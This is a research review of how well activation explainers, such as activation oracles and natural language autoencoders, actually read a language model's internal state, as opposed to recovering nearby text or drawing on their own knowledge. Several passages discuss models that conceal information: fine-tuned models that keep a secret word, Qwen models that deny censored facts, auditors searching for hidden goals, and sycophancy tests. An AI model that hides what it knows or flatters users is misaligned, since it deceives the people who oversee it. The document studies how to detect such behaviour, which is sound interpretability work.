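The explainer is right 80% of the time in every row, so you can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it is the only source of evidence or whether fifty easily obtained samples would be enough.

### A measured gain over shuffled explanations

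Denamganaï measured a related quantity by comparing real explanations with explanations of other conversations. The study used 96 chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short true statements about each conversation, then changed one or two claims in each statement to make up to eight false versions. Its instructions gave the example of changing a request about a Python function to one about JavaScript.

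A separate model, acting as judge, read an explanation of an activation from the end of the conversation and picked the statement that the explanation supported. Its score was the share of false versions ranked below the true one, where 0.5 is chance. With a natural language autoencoder's explanations of Qwen's activations, the judge scored 0.615. With explanations from the wrong conversations, it still scored 0.563, possibly because an edited sentence can sound less natural than the original. This second score is the floor, and the study reports how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right explanation covers:

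$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

The autoencoder for Gemma gained 26%. An activation oracle for Gemma gained 19% when it read the same layer as the autoencoder, and 8% at the layer its developers normally use for evaluation. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 99.7%. The explainers did much better when the false options described other conversations, with the autoencoders gaining 73% and 77% and the oracle 60% and 47%. The explanations therefore conveyed the gist of a conversation but few of its details.

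These percentages measure ranking, not bits, and they are gains over a wrong explanation instead of over the text. Every statement in this test can be judged from the conversation alone, so a perfect reader of the conversation would gain nothing from an explanation. Beating the floor, which is the score with a wrong explanation, shows that an explanation depends on the activation, but an explanation could do this just by recovering the text. The floor can also exaggerate the gain, because a wrong explanation may mislead the judge, while no explanation would leave it neutral. One of the study's other scoring methods had a floor of 0.32, well below chance.

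The second experiment tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. The subject models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, after a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. For every case where it had, Denamganaï made a matching prompt in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two kinds of case with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma.

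The explanations contained almost none of this information. None of the autoencoders' 465 explanations for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No judge reading an explanation gained more than 8%, and one judge fell about 4% below its floor when reading the oracle's descriptions.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of shuffling. Hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the matching hints often pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers could predict that every wrong hint had changed the answer, and reach an AUC of 0.82 on one question set without knowing anything about the subject model. Shuffling the evidence doesn't reveal this shortcut because it also removes the question. Denamganaï therefore separately scored the cases where every hint was wrong. The gains from explanations of Qwen's activations were slightly larger in those cases,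 but no more than about 8%.

The comparison with the explainers favored the probe, which was trained on labeled examples of this exact distinction at the best of nine positions. The oracle received only the instruction "Describe this text." and an activation from a layer it wasn't trained on, so it might have revealed more if asked directly about the hint. The probe result does show that the information was in the activation and easy to extract. But anyone who can rerun the model without the hint can get the same information without using activations, which is how the study got its labels.

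### Vague answers and misplaced confidence

Any of these measures depends on how researchers score the answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle 77 questions about 33 pieces of written reasoning, and a judge model classed 49.4% of the answers as vague. A typical answer was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of most mathematical reasoning. A grader who checks only whether answers are correct gives such a claim as much credit as a more specific one. Denamganaï defines a claim's informativeness as $-\log_2$ of the share of activations it is true of. By that measure, a claim true of nine in ten activations carries about 0.15 bits, and one true of one in a thousand carries about 10.

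More specific answers are also easier to get wrong. Bauer and colleagues changed how they trained their oracle and raised its specificity score from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance. Hallucinations increased at first, which they attribute to the oracle making more concrete claims. A score in bits accounts for both effects because it rises when a reader assigns high probability to a specific truth and falls when the reader assigns high probability to a specific falsehood.

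A yes/no score can hide information too. On a test for sycophancy, where a model bends its answer to please the user, Bauer and colleagues' original oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, and its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the gap between its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" was usually larger in the sycophantic cases, and scoring that gap gave an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this explains the near-chance results on sycophancy that Jakkli and colleagues had reported. That may not be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used AUC and found only 0.55 to 0.60. Their test would have the same problem only if they had scored the written answers instead of the probabilities.

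A high AUC means the scores are in a useful order, but the reader also has to know how far to trust each answer. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the reader in the invented example had assigned 99% probability to the explainer's answers, but they were still right only 80% of the time. The reader's average loss would be 1.34 bits, worse than the one bit it started with, so the gain would be −0.34 bits.

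Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting a confidence score from an oracle on the secret-word test, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Each range covers the four oracles.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
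|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number the oracle writes when asked | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

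The written number was useless because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only about 22% of cases. Agreement among samples worked much better, and Bauer and colleagues found the same on their version of the test. Keeping only the answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases.

Scoring the candidate words directly also recovered information that was missing from the oracles' written answers. When a written answer was wrong, it was usually a generic word such as "secret" or "password" and not one of the twenty candidates. In a third to a half of those cases, the right word still scored highest among the candidates. But the candidate list is itself evidence, so a fair baseline reader has to receive it too. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. For that situation,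 Torrielli and colleagues recommend using sample agreement or answer probability to decide which answers to check first, rather than treating either as the chance that an answer is right.

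## Recovering the surrounding text from an activation

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracle on roughly one million examples. In 600,000 of them, the task is to predict the tokens next to an activation, and half of those tasks are about the tokens that came before it. An oracle can often answer the system-prompt and classification questions too by first recovering the text, so the training rewards text inversion.

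*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a subject model that writes about modular arithmetic and then backtracks. The oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. It may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered a phrase from a few tokens earlier. The oracle is good at recovering phrases. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it for the previous tokens in a chain of thought, it reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap) of 45%, while a language model that saw only the words at the probed positions reached 19.5%. For the next tokens, the scores were 38% and 30%.

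As one precaution, Karvonen and colleagues supply only a single activation in two thirds of their classification examples, because the oracle could solve many of the tasks by text inversion if it received the whole sequence. This makes recovering the text harder but still possible, since one activation also contains information from earlier tokens. Training on nearby tokens is not the only source of the problem. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes an explainer trained on how well a second step could rebuild the activation from its descriptions, and its outputs were still usually guesses about the surrounding context.

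Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different inputs to different activations, so with fixed weights the activations determine the text. They found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six models, and they built an algorithm that recovers the exact input in time proportional to its length. Ordinary recovery takes more computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) searches for ten-token inputs to GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, with a budget of 1,000 optimization steps. An explainer does no such search, so only experiments can show how much text it recovers.

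### Answering from a reconstruction

Li and colleagues measured how well a model can do with text alone. They used six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to test explainers. For example, the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read a passage that mentioned a country, and the explainer had to name the country's currency. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Llama received the passage and the question as text, with no activations.

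To test inversion directly, they then trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its layer-15 activations. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama only the rebuilt text and the question. The table shows the share of correct answers for each method.

| Question | LatentQA explainer | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
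| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On average, the trained explainer did no better than a model that read the passage, or even one that read a reconstruction of it. With Ministral-8B in place of Llama, the text-only model scored 0.68 and the explainer scored 0.61.

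The explainer beat the text-only model by a statistically significant margin on both athlete questions. The activations may contain extra information, but the scoring could also explain the lead. An ordinary chat model often writes a long preamble and can run out of its 20 tokens before it answers, whereas the explainer had learned to answer briefly.

The Patchscopes scores are less reliable. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into every layer of the explainer in turn and gave credit if any of the outputs contained the answer. When they reran the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still below the text-only score.

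The quality of the reconstruction depends on how many activations the inverter receives. With one from every token, the rebuilt text matched the original almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With a single activation, the score was 6 or 13, depending on the inverter. The single-activation reconstructions often kept the form of a sentence but lost its details. A release date of May 2, 2003 became September 23, 2003, and a team's move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium.

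Even these poor reconstructions led to correct answers about 31% of the time with the better inverter. Patchscopes reached 38% with its many attempts, but only about 10% when it was also limited to reading from one layer and writing into one.

These results show that text inversion would be enough to reach the LatentQA explainer's average score, but the explainer could reach that score by a different method. To find out which method an explainer uses, researchers have to ask it questions that the text can't answer, such as Li and colleagues' questions about invented people, or change the subject model's state and check whether the explainer's answer changes to match.

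### Holding the nearby words fixed

Jakkli and colleagues tried the second approach with 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one version was complete and the other left out something essential. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 fragments of the subject model's reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that didn't show which version the model had read. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

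In the model's natural reasoning, the oracle flagged missing information 59% of the time for complete problems and 78% for incomplete ones. This difference disappeared when the researchers spliced the exact fragments from the complete problems into the reasoning about the incomplete ones, where the rate was 57%. The oracle gave the same verdict on a fragment in 53 of 54 cases, whichever problem the model was working on. It apparently responded to the words in the fragments and not to the state of the model reading them. It also never correctly named the missing information.

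If we treat the 54 cases as independent, the true rate of changed verdicts is probably below 10%. They aren't fully independent, since they come from only 25 pairs, but the result is still hard to reconcile with an oracle that reliably detects confusion. The result is weaker evidence about what the activations contain. A model may not represent a missing measurement at every word, and an explainer can't recover information that an activation lacks. A probe trained on the same activations could test whether the information is present.

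In their other experiment, the researchers took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack. They edited the earlier reasoning to introduce a different mistake and left the probed tokens unchanged. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The probed tokens were ". Wait," in both versions. The oracle's explanation changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the result "beyond the last digit".

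The oracle updated correctly in 8 of 15 cases, gave the same response as before in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2. All 8 correct answers restated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. In the multiplication example, the phrase "units digit" appeared just before those tokens in the edited text.

We would expect this from text inversion, but an oracle that read the model's reasons could easily give the same answers, because the reason for backtracking is often the last thing mentioned. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge this, and they didn't filter the edited cases for reasons that a reader could find nearby. The sample is also small. An oracle that could identify a reason without a nearby keyword in 15% of such cases would still have about a 9% chance of failing in all 15 attempts.

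Both experiments fix only the probed words. The text before them still differs, and an activation contains information about that text too. An oracle that recovered the whole problem could therefore pass the swimming-pool test through inversion alone, so passing would be ambiguous. Failing is more informative, because it suggests that the oracle neither read the model's state nor recovered the distant text. AObench, Bauer and colleagues' benchmark for oracles, includes a test with the same limitation. It takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. They rightly call this a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses more than surface tokens, but it can't show whether the oracle used the model's conclusions or the earlier words that led to them.

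To vary the activation while holding the entire text fixed, researchers have to change the model's weights or edit the activation itself. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed the weights. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four models, each to keep a different word secret ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), then gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions in the shared text, a natural language autoencoder named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain that difference, because the text was the same for all three copies. However, the fine-tuning may have made the secret unusually easy to read, and the test doesn't show that explainers can detect ordinary changes of state within a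 single model.

Editing the activation also gives more encouraging results. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to a model's activations. At low strength, the model's reply barely changed and a language model that read it detected nothing, but the oracle described the model as contemplating "the mysteries of the sea". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words to form an analogy, like "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy", and checks whether an explainer names the expected fourth word. The explainer did so in 80% to 87% of descriptions at the best position. The rate was 91% to 95% among descriptions that omitted two of the input words, so the explainer did not need to restate those words first to produce the answer.

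In both cases, the answer was not in any text the model had read. But adding a pirate vector probably makes an activation resemble one from a passage about pirates, so an explainer that is good at inversion might describe the activation by recovering a passage that never existed. Success here shows that the explainer responds to the vector, but not whether it can also read a model's doubts or intentions.

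### Removing what a reader could have answered

Another way to control for inversion is to have a reader attempt the same questions and discard the ones it gets right. Jakkli and colleagues did this for backtracking. They generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning about arithmetic problems and selected 2,300 points where the model changed course and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, the model wrote that the final result should be −4006, then that it should verify the last step again. The oracle had to identify what the model was uncertain about, what information it lacked or what alternatives it was considering.

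A grader judged about 230 of the oracle's answers, or 10%, both correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. About 100 remained, or roughly 5% of all the oracle's answers.

This filter leaves the cases where the oracle's answer gave that particular reader new information. It doesn't measure how often the oracle read the model's state. That rate could be higher, because the filter also removes cases where the oracle read the state correctly but the text revealed the same thing. It could also be lower, because a stronger reader might have answered some of the remaining hundred, and an oracle that makes 2,300 guesses about arithmetic will get some right by chance. Running the same questions with activations from other problems would show how often that happens.

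In two more baselines, a language model answered 0 of 181 questions correctly when it saw only the probed tokens, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. Knowing the problem in the prompt was often enough to guess what might go wrong, so an oracle could get many answers right by recovering the problem from the activation.

The oracle seemed to do better on multiple-choice questions about why the model was changing course, answering 66% correctly compared with 47% for a reader of the probed tokens. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. The reader also again lacked the earlier text, which the oracle might have recovered.

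The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include tasks that control for inversion and a run in which the oracle receives no activations. The run without activations shows when an oracle answers from its own knowledge, but it can't detect inversion, because the oracle then has no text to recover.

### Questions about text not yet written

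Bauer and colleagues tried to discourage inversion during training. They argue that answering LatentQA's questions requires details of a complicated prompt, and that these details often aren't clearly present in the activations. An oracle trained on such questions learns to recover what text it can and guess the rest. The questions are also about the model's instructions rather than its own reasoning.

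Bauer and colleagues' replacement questions are about what they call "unarticulated completions". Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the questions about the second part of a chain of thought, choosing ones that the words of the first part don't easily answer. The oracle receives activations only from the first part, so recovering those words should be of little use to it.

These questions alone raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three training runs. With other changes, including activations from several layers, the score reached 0.435. The benchmark combines eleven tests, from finding secret words to predicting the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. A higher total indicates a better oracle, but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from less inversion. The new questions are also more specific and concern text that the subject model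 wrote itself, and either difference could have helped.

The design also depends on Sonnet's judgment of what a reader could infer. An oracle starts as a copy of the subject model, so if it recovers the first part of the reasoning, it may continue the argument much as the subject model did. A question that looks hard to Sonnet could therefore be easy for the oracle. Bauer and colleagues advise researchers to check explicitly that a model without activations fails at a task before using that task to evaluate an oracle.

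They ran a demanding version of this check themselves. They trained a model on the same objective as the oracle but gave it the full preceding text instead of the activations. Since this model was a copy of the subject model, it could compute the same activations internally. It performed similarly to the oracle. They ran this baseline only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result held on every task, an oracle could still show which activation contains a piece of information, or help compare two models, but it would offer no advantage for monitoring a model whose text people can already read.

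### When recovering the text is the aim

Other researchers train explainers to recover text on purpose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces AVPO, a method that aims to reduce hallucination. An inverter rebuilds the source text from the activation at the text's last token, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text. Anyone can read the rebuilt text to see what an answer was based on.

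To improve the inverter, the researchers sample eight reconstructions of each text, score them, and train the inverter to prefer the better ones. For a source text $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the score is

$$R(x, \hat{x}) = 0.35\,G(x, \hat{x}) + 0.35\,D(x, \hat{x}) + 0.30\,A(x, \hat{x})$$

$G$ measures whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer to a question about the text's gist, and $D$ does the same for a detail. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the original text, and it falls if the reconstruction omits some or adds others.

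On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the average gist and detail score from 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for a LatentQA explainer. In a test on one-sentence medical summaries, three explainers trained on questions invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, while AVPO did so in 10%. AVPO recovered the correct name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1% to 9% for the others.

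The reward explains little of the drop in invented names, because the inverter invented them in only 6% of cases before preference training. The two-step design is a likelier cause, because the second model has no name to report if the rebuilt text contains none. The extra training also reduced the share of patients whose sex the method got right from 96% to 70%, the same as with no information about the patient, and left 28% of its reconstructions of the main test texts consisting largely of repeated phrases.

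All these scores measure accuracy by agreement with the source text, which makes sense for catching fabrication. The source text is one of the few things about an activation that researchers can check, and an explainer that invents a patient's name gives people reason to doubt its claims about hidden goals. But the scores also penalize insight, because a name that the model represented internally but the passage never mentioned loses as many points as an invented one. Training on these scores could therefore remove the content that an auditor most wants to find.

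Recovering text is more useful when the vector has no source text. Researchers often want to interpret directions that they computed themselves, such as a steering vector, which they add to activations to change a model's behavior. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, interpret an activation by generating inputs that produce similar ones. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a model to write text that activates a given direction $v$ as strongly as possible. Its reward is

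$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\left(v, h_t(x)\right)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the subject model's activation at token $t$ of the generated text $x$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The method was tested on 334 steering vectors for known concepts. For each vector, a judge read eight generated texts and tried to pick the right concept from ten options. The judge was right in 95.8% of cases, compared with 92.8% when it read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions and 61.4% when it read the best-matching passages from a search through 10 million tokens of web text.

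Unlike a description, a generated text can be checked without another model's judgment, by running the subject model on it and measuring the cosine. A high cosine shows that the text activates the direction, but not what the direction does later in the computation. The judge also still had to infer the concept from the examples.

The same check can help when the source text is known. In Li and colleagues' example, the inverter replaced one release date with another, which could mean that the activation hardly distinguishes the dates or that the inverter failed to recover the difference. Running the subject model on both sentences and comparing the activations would help show which explanation is right. If the activations are nearly identical, the model retained little about the date at that position, but if they are far apart, the inverter may well have missed a date that the activation encodes.

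## Answers drawn from the explainer's own knowledge

An explainer asked about a country's currency may recover the word "Japan" from an activation, but it still needs the fact that Japan uses the yen. The subject model may have retrieved that fact, in which case the activation may contain it, but the explainer may also have learned it in its own training. Most explainers start as copies of the subject model, so the two have learned almost exactly the same facts. When both have learned the same fact, a correct answer doesn't show whether it came from the activation or from the explainer's training.

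The wording of the question can also affect the answer. When Li and colleagues reworded their factual questions without changing the meaning, a LatentQA explainer's accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. It fell further when they suggested a wrong answer, along the lines of "I think the answer is the peso". The activations were the same each time, so the drops in accuracy came from the changes to the question.

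### Removing or replacing the activation

The simplest control is to ask the explainer the same question without an activation. Its score then measures how well it can answer using only the question and its own knowledge. Researchers sometimes know the limit on this score in advance, such as one in twenty for the secret-word test that Torrielli and colleagues ran, but questions about real countries or historical events have no such limit.

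Removing the activation also gives the explainer a prompt unlike those in its training, which may change how it behaves. A random vector keeps the prompt's format but is still an unfamiliar input. An activation from a different text avoids both problems. If the explainer gives the same answer whichever activation it receives, the answer probably didn't come from the activation. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a similar case. The oracle was asked what number Qwen3-32B was about to write, and it said 10 for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was the oracle's second choice.

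Graders need a similar control, because they may find what they are looking for in any description. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used activation oracles to look for quirks that researchers had trained into small models. A separate judge for each kind of quirk scored how well the oracle's descriptions revealed that quirk. To estimate the noise floor, the study also had each judge score descriptions of models with a different quirk. It skipped the pairing of two food-related quirks because they shared prompts.

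An explainer can pass all of these controls and still supply the final fact itself. If researchers replaced an activation from a passage about Japan with one from a passage about Brazil, the explainer could change its answer from "yen" to "real" after decoding only the country's name. To find out which model supplied the fact, researchers need a subject model that contains information the explainer lacks.

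### Invented biographies

Li and colleagues built a test called PersonaQA for this purpose. They made up 72 people and gave each one a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person and fine-tuned the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, on these texts. For the test, the subject model read only "My name is" and the person's name. The explainer received the resulting activations and had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of".

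The data has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The table shows the average accuracy over the six kinds of fact. The text-only model read the name and the question but received no activations.

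| Method | Facts that fit the name | Shuffled facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LatentQA explainer | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The LatentQA explainer and a version built on Ministral-8B were probably guessing each person's country from the name instead of reading the subject model's new knowledge. They named the right country for 72% and 100% of people, respectively (first column), but for only 3% and 1% after shuffling.

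Li and colleagues checked this by taking activations from the subject model trained on shuffled facts and comparing the explainer's answers with the original, unshuffled facts. The explainer named the original country 94% of the time, compared with 72% when the subject model had learned those original facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the answers came from the explainer's own associations. The associations could also have come from the subject model, though, because fine-tuning it on a few hundred texts that place Mohammad Aziz in France wouldn't necessarily erase its association between the name and Pakistan. In either case, the explainer's answers didn't reflect what the subject model had learned in fine-tuning.

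Patchscopes' scores on shuffled facts come mostly from sports and board games, where it reached 24% and 27%. Patchscopes again had many attempts at each answer. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama the same number of attempts without activations, it reached 19% on both. There are few popular sports and board games, so repeated guessing often finds the right one.

### Why the score was zero

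The subject model had learned most of the invented facts, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the zero. When prompted with a name and a phrase such as "is from", it completed about 70% of the facts correctly, while an untrained Llama completed none.

Still, the information may not have been in the activations. A model that reads "My name is Gravos Brixuna" might retrieve that person's favorite drink only when a later word makes it relevant. The test also requires the explainer to write a word like "zephyrball", which it has never seen, so an explainer that detected only some kind of ball game would get no credit.

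Li and colleagues next trained the explainer on the invented world. They made a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. The subject model learned about all 200 people, but the explainer learned about only 160 before its LatentQA training. The test used the other 40. The LatentQA explainer now averaged 24%, Patchscopes 35% and a linear probe on the subject model's activations 25%.

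Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that an explainer succeeds only if it shares the subject model's knowledge. However, the explainer had never learned the facts about those 40 people. It had learned the vocabulary and the possible answers, and that might be all it needed to express something it read. That knowledge would also help it guess, since a random choice among ten answers is right 10% of the time.

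The reverse test gives clearer evidence. The subject model was a plain Llama with no training on the invented world, while the explainer had been trained on it, including the names used in the test. The LatentQA explainer averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%, slightly more than when the subject model had been trained on the facts. The two tests used different people, so the small increase means little. But every correct answer in the reverse test must have come from the explainer, either from its training or by guessing, because the subject model didn't contain the facts. Someone using this explainer to study the subject model would have wrongly concluded that it contained facts about people who were absent from its training data.

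### Facts trained into the subject model

Karvonen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about activation oracles. The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so they built their own version with 100 people and 50,000 training texts. They used only shuffled facts, so a person's name doesn't help predict them, but the vocabulary is still ordinary. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B on the texts, then applied oracles trained on the original models to those copies. The oracles had never learned these facts, and the prompt contained only a name.

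On these three models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for the full oracle. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, but the broader training mixture made no clear difference there.

These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' score of zero, which came from wholly invented facts that Karvonen and colleagues didn't test. The closest comparison is on shuffled facts, where Li and colleagues' LatentQA explainer averaged about 4%. Training may explain much of the remaining difference. An oracle for Qwen3-8B trained only on the LatentQA system-prompt questions also did poorly, but it improved greatly after Karvonen and colleagues added classification and text prediction to the training. The two studies also used different subject models and different people, and Karvonen and colleagues accepted some alternative spellings and synonyms.

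Even 14% may underestimate what the oracles can do, because the subject models' new knowledge was fragile. The models correctly answered over 80% of open questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55% of yes/no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", which is close to guessing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not robustly encode the facts. For Llama and Qwen, the oracles did better on the yes/no questions than the fine-tuned models did, though anyone able to query those models would learn more by asking them the open questions.

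Shuffling removes the link between names and facts but leaves some answers more common than others, so an oracle that answered "football" for everyone would get some right. The untrained explainer's 5% is a poor estimate of the accuracy possible from such guessing, because an untrained explainer often fails to give a usable answer. Running the oracle on the wrong person's activations would give a better estimate. If accuracy stayed near 14%, the oracle would be guessing common answers, and if it fell close to zero, the oracle would be reading facts about individuals.

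Secret-word models provide further evidence that oracles can report what a subject model learned in fine-tuning. Together with the improvement on PersonaQA, this evidence makes it unlikely that oracles rely entirely on their own knowledge. But an oracle that can read an unfamiliar fact from an activation may not do so when its own knowledge already supplies an answer.

### Questions that Chinese models answer falsely

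Jakkli and colleagues tested such a case. Qwen3 models have learned facts about topics the Chinese government censors, but often deny them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle might reveal what the model is withholding. The researchers gave Qwen prompts about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and the detention of Uyghurs, then asked the oracle whether the model was hiding information. They also ran the oracle without activations and asked an ordinary copy of Qwen to answer from the conversation's text. The table shows how many of three answers detected the censorship.

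| Topic | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Text-only Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tiananmen | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uyghurs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

On every topic, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it already knew the facts. The researchers suspect that its training had weakened the restrictions on discussing them.

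With only nine answers in each condition, the difference between five and seven could easily be chance. The result also doesn't prove that the oracle ignored the activations when it had them, since they might have carried some of the subject model's reluctance into its answers. But the no-activation run does show that correct answers here are not evidence that the oracle read the activations. The oracle also distinguished the sensitive topics from ordinary ones every time, but it could do that just by recognizing the topic.

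A better test would use a subject model that conceals a fact the explainer has never learned. This is harder to set up with a real model than with one fine-tuned in a laboratory, because the most natural explainer is a copy of the subject model, which has learned the same facts.

### Models that explain themselves

Researchers use copies of the target model as explainers because they usually work better. When Li and colleagues had a Ministral explainer read Llama's activations, it answered only about 8% of the factual questions, far fewer than a Llama explainer did. Ministral did well on the same questions from text alone, so it must have had trouble reading the activations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have helped.

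*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the advantage of copies as indirect evidence for the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model has special access to its own computations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used the results of experiments on the subject model as the correct answers.

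One experiment changes an activation and records what happens. The subject model $\mathcal{M}$ reads a sentence $x$, such as "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activation $h$ at one token $t$ and a block of layers $\ell$ with the activation from another sentence $x'$, such as "Rome is the capital of":

$$\mathcal{M}\left(x;\; h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\right)$$

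The output might stay "France" or change to "Italy". An explainer receives the original sentence, the location and the inserted activation, and must predict the output. In the other experiment, the subject model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer must predict how the answer would change without the hint. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

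| Subject model | Explainer | Inserted activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained without the activation | 59.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained without the activation | 45.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

In both experiments, each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. This ability came from training, because untrained copies got fewer than 10% of predictions exactly right.

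In the hint experiment, the explainer reads the question and the hint as text and receives no activations. Because it is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, it can work out how it would answer without the hint, and its answer will usually match the subject model's. To do this, it needs to resemble the subject model but doesn't need to observe its internal state. As in Denamganaï's hint experiment, rerunning the subject model without the hint gives the exact answer.

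Resemblance also explains much of the advantage in the other experiment. Without the activation, the self-explainers scored only 3 to 4 percentage points lower and still beat the other model, which did receive it. At least half of each model's advantage therefore remained. The models may be able to predict much of the result from the sentence and location alone, since a change at some tokens almost always alters the output.

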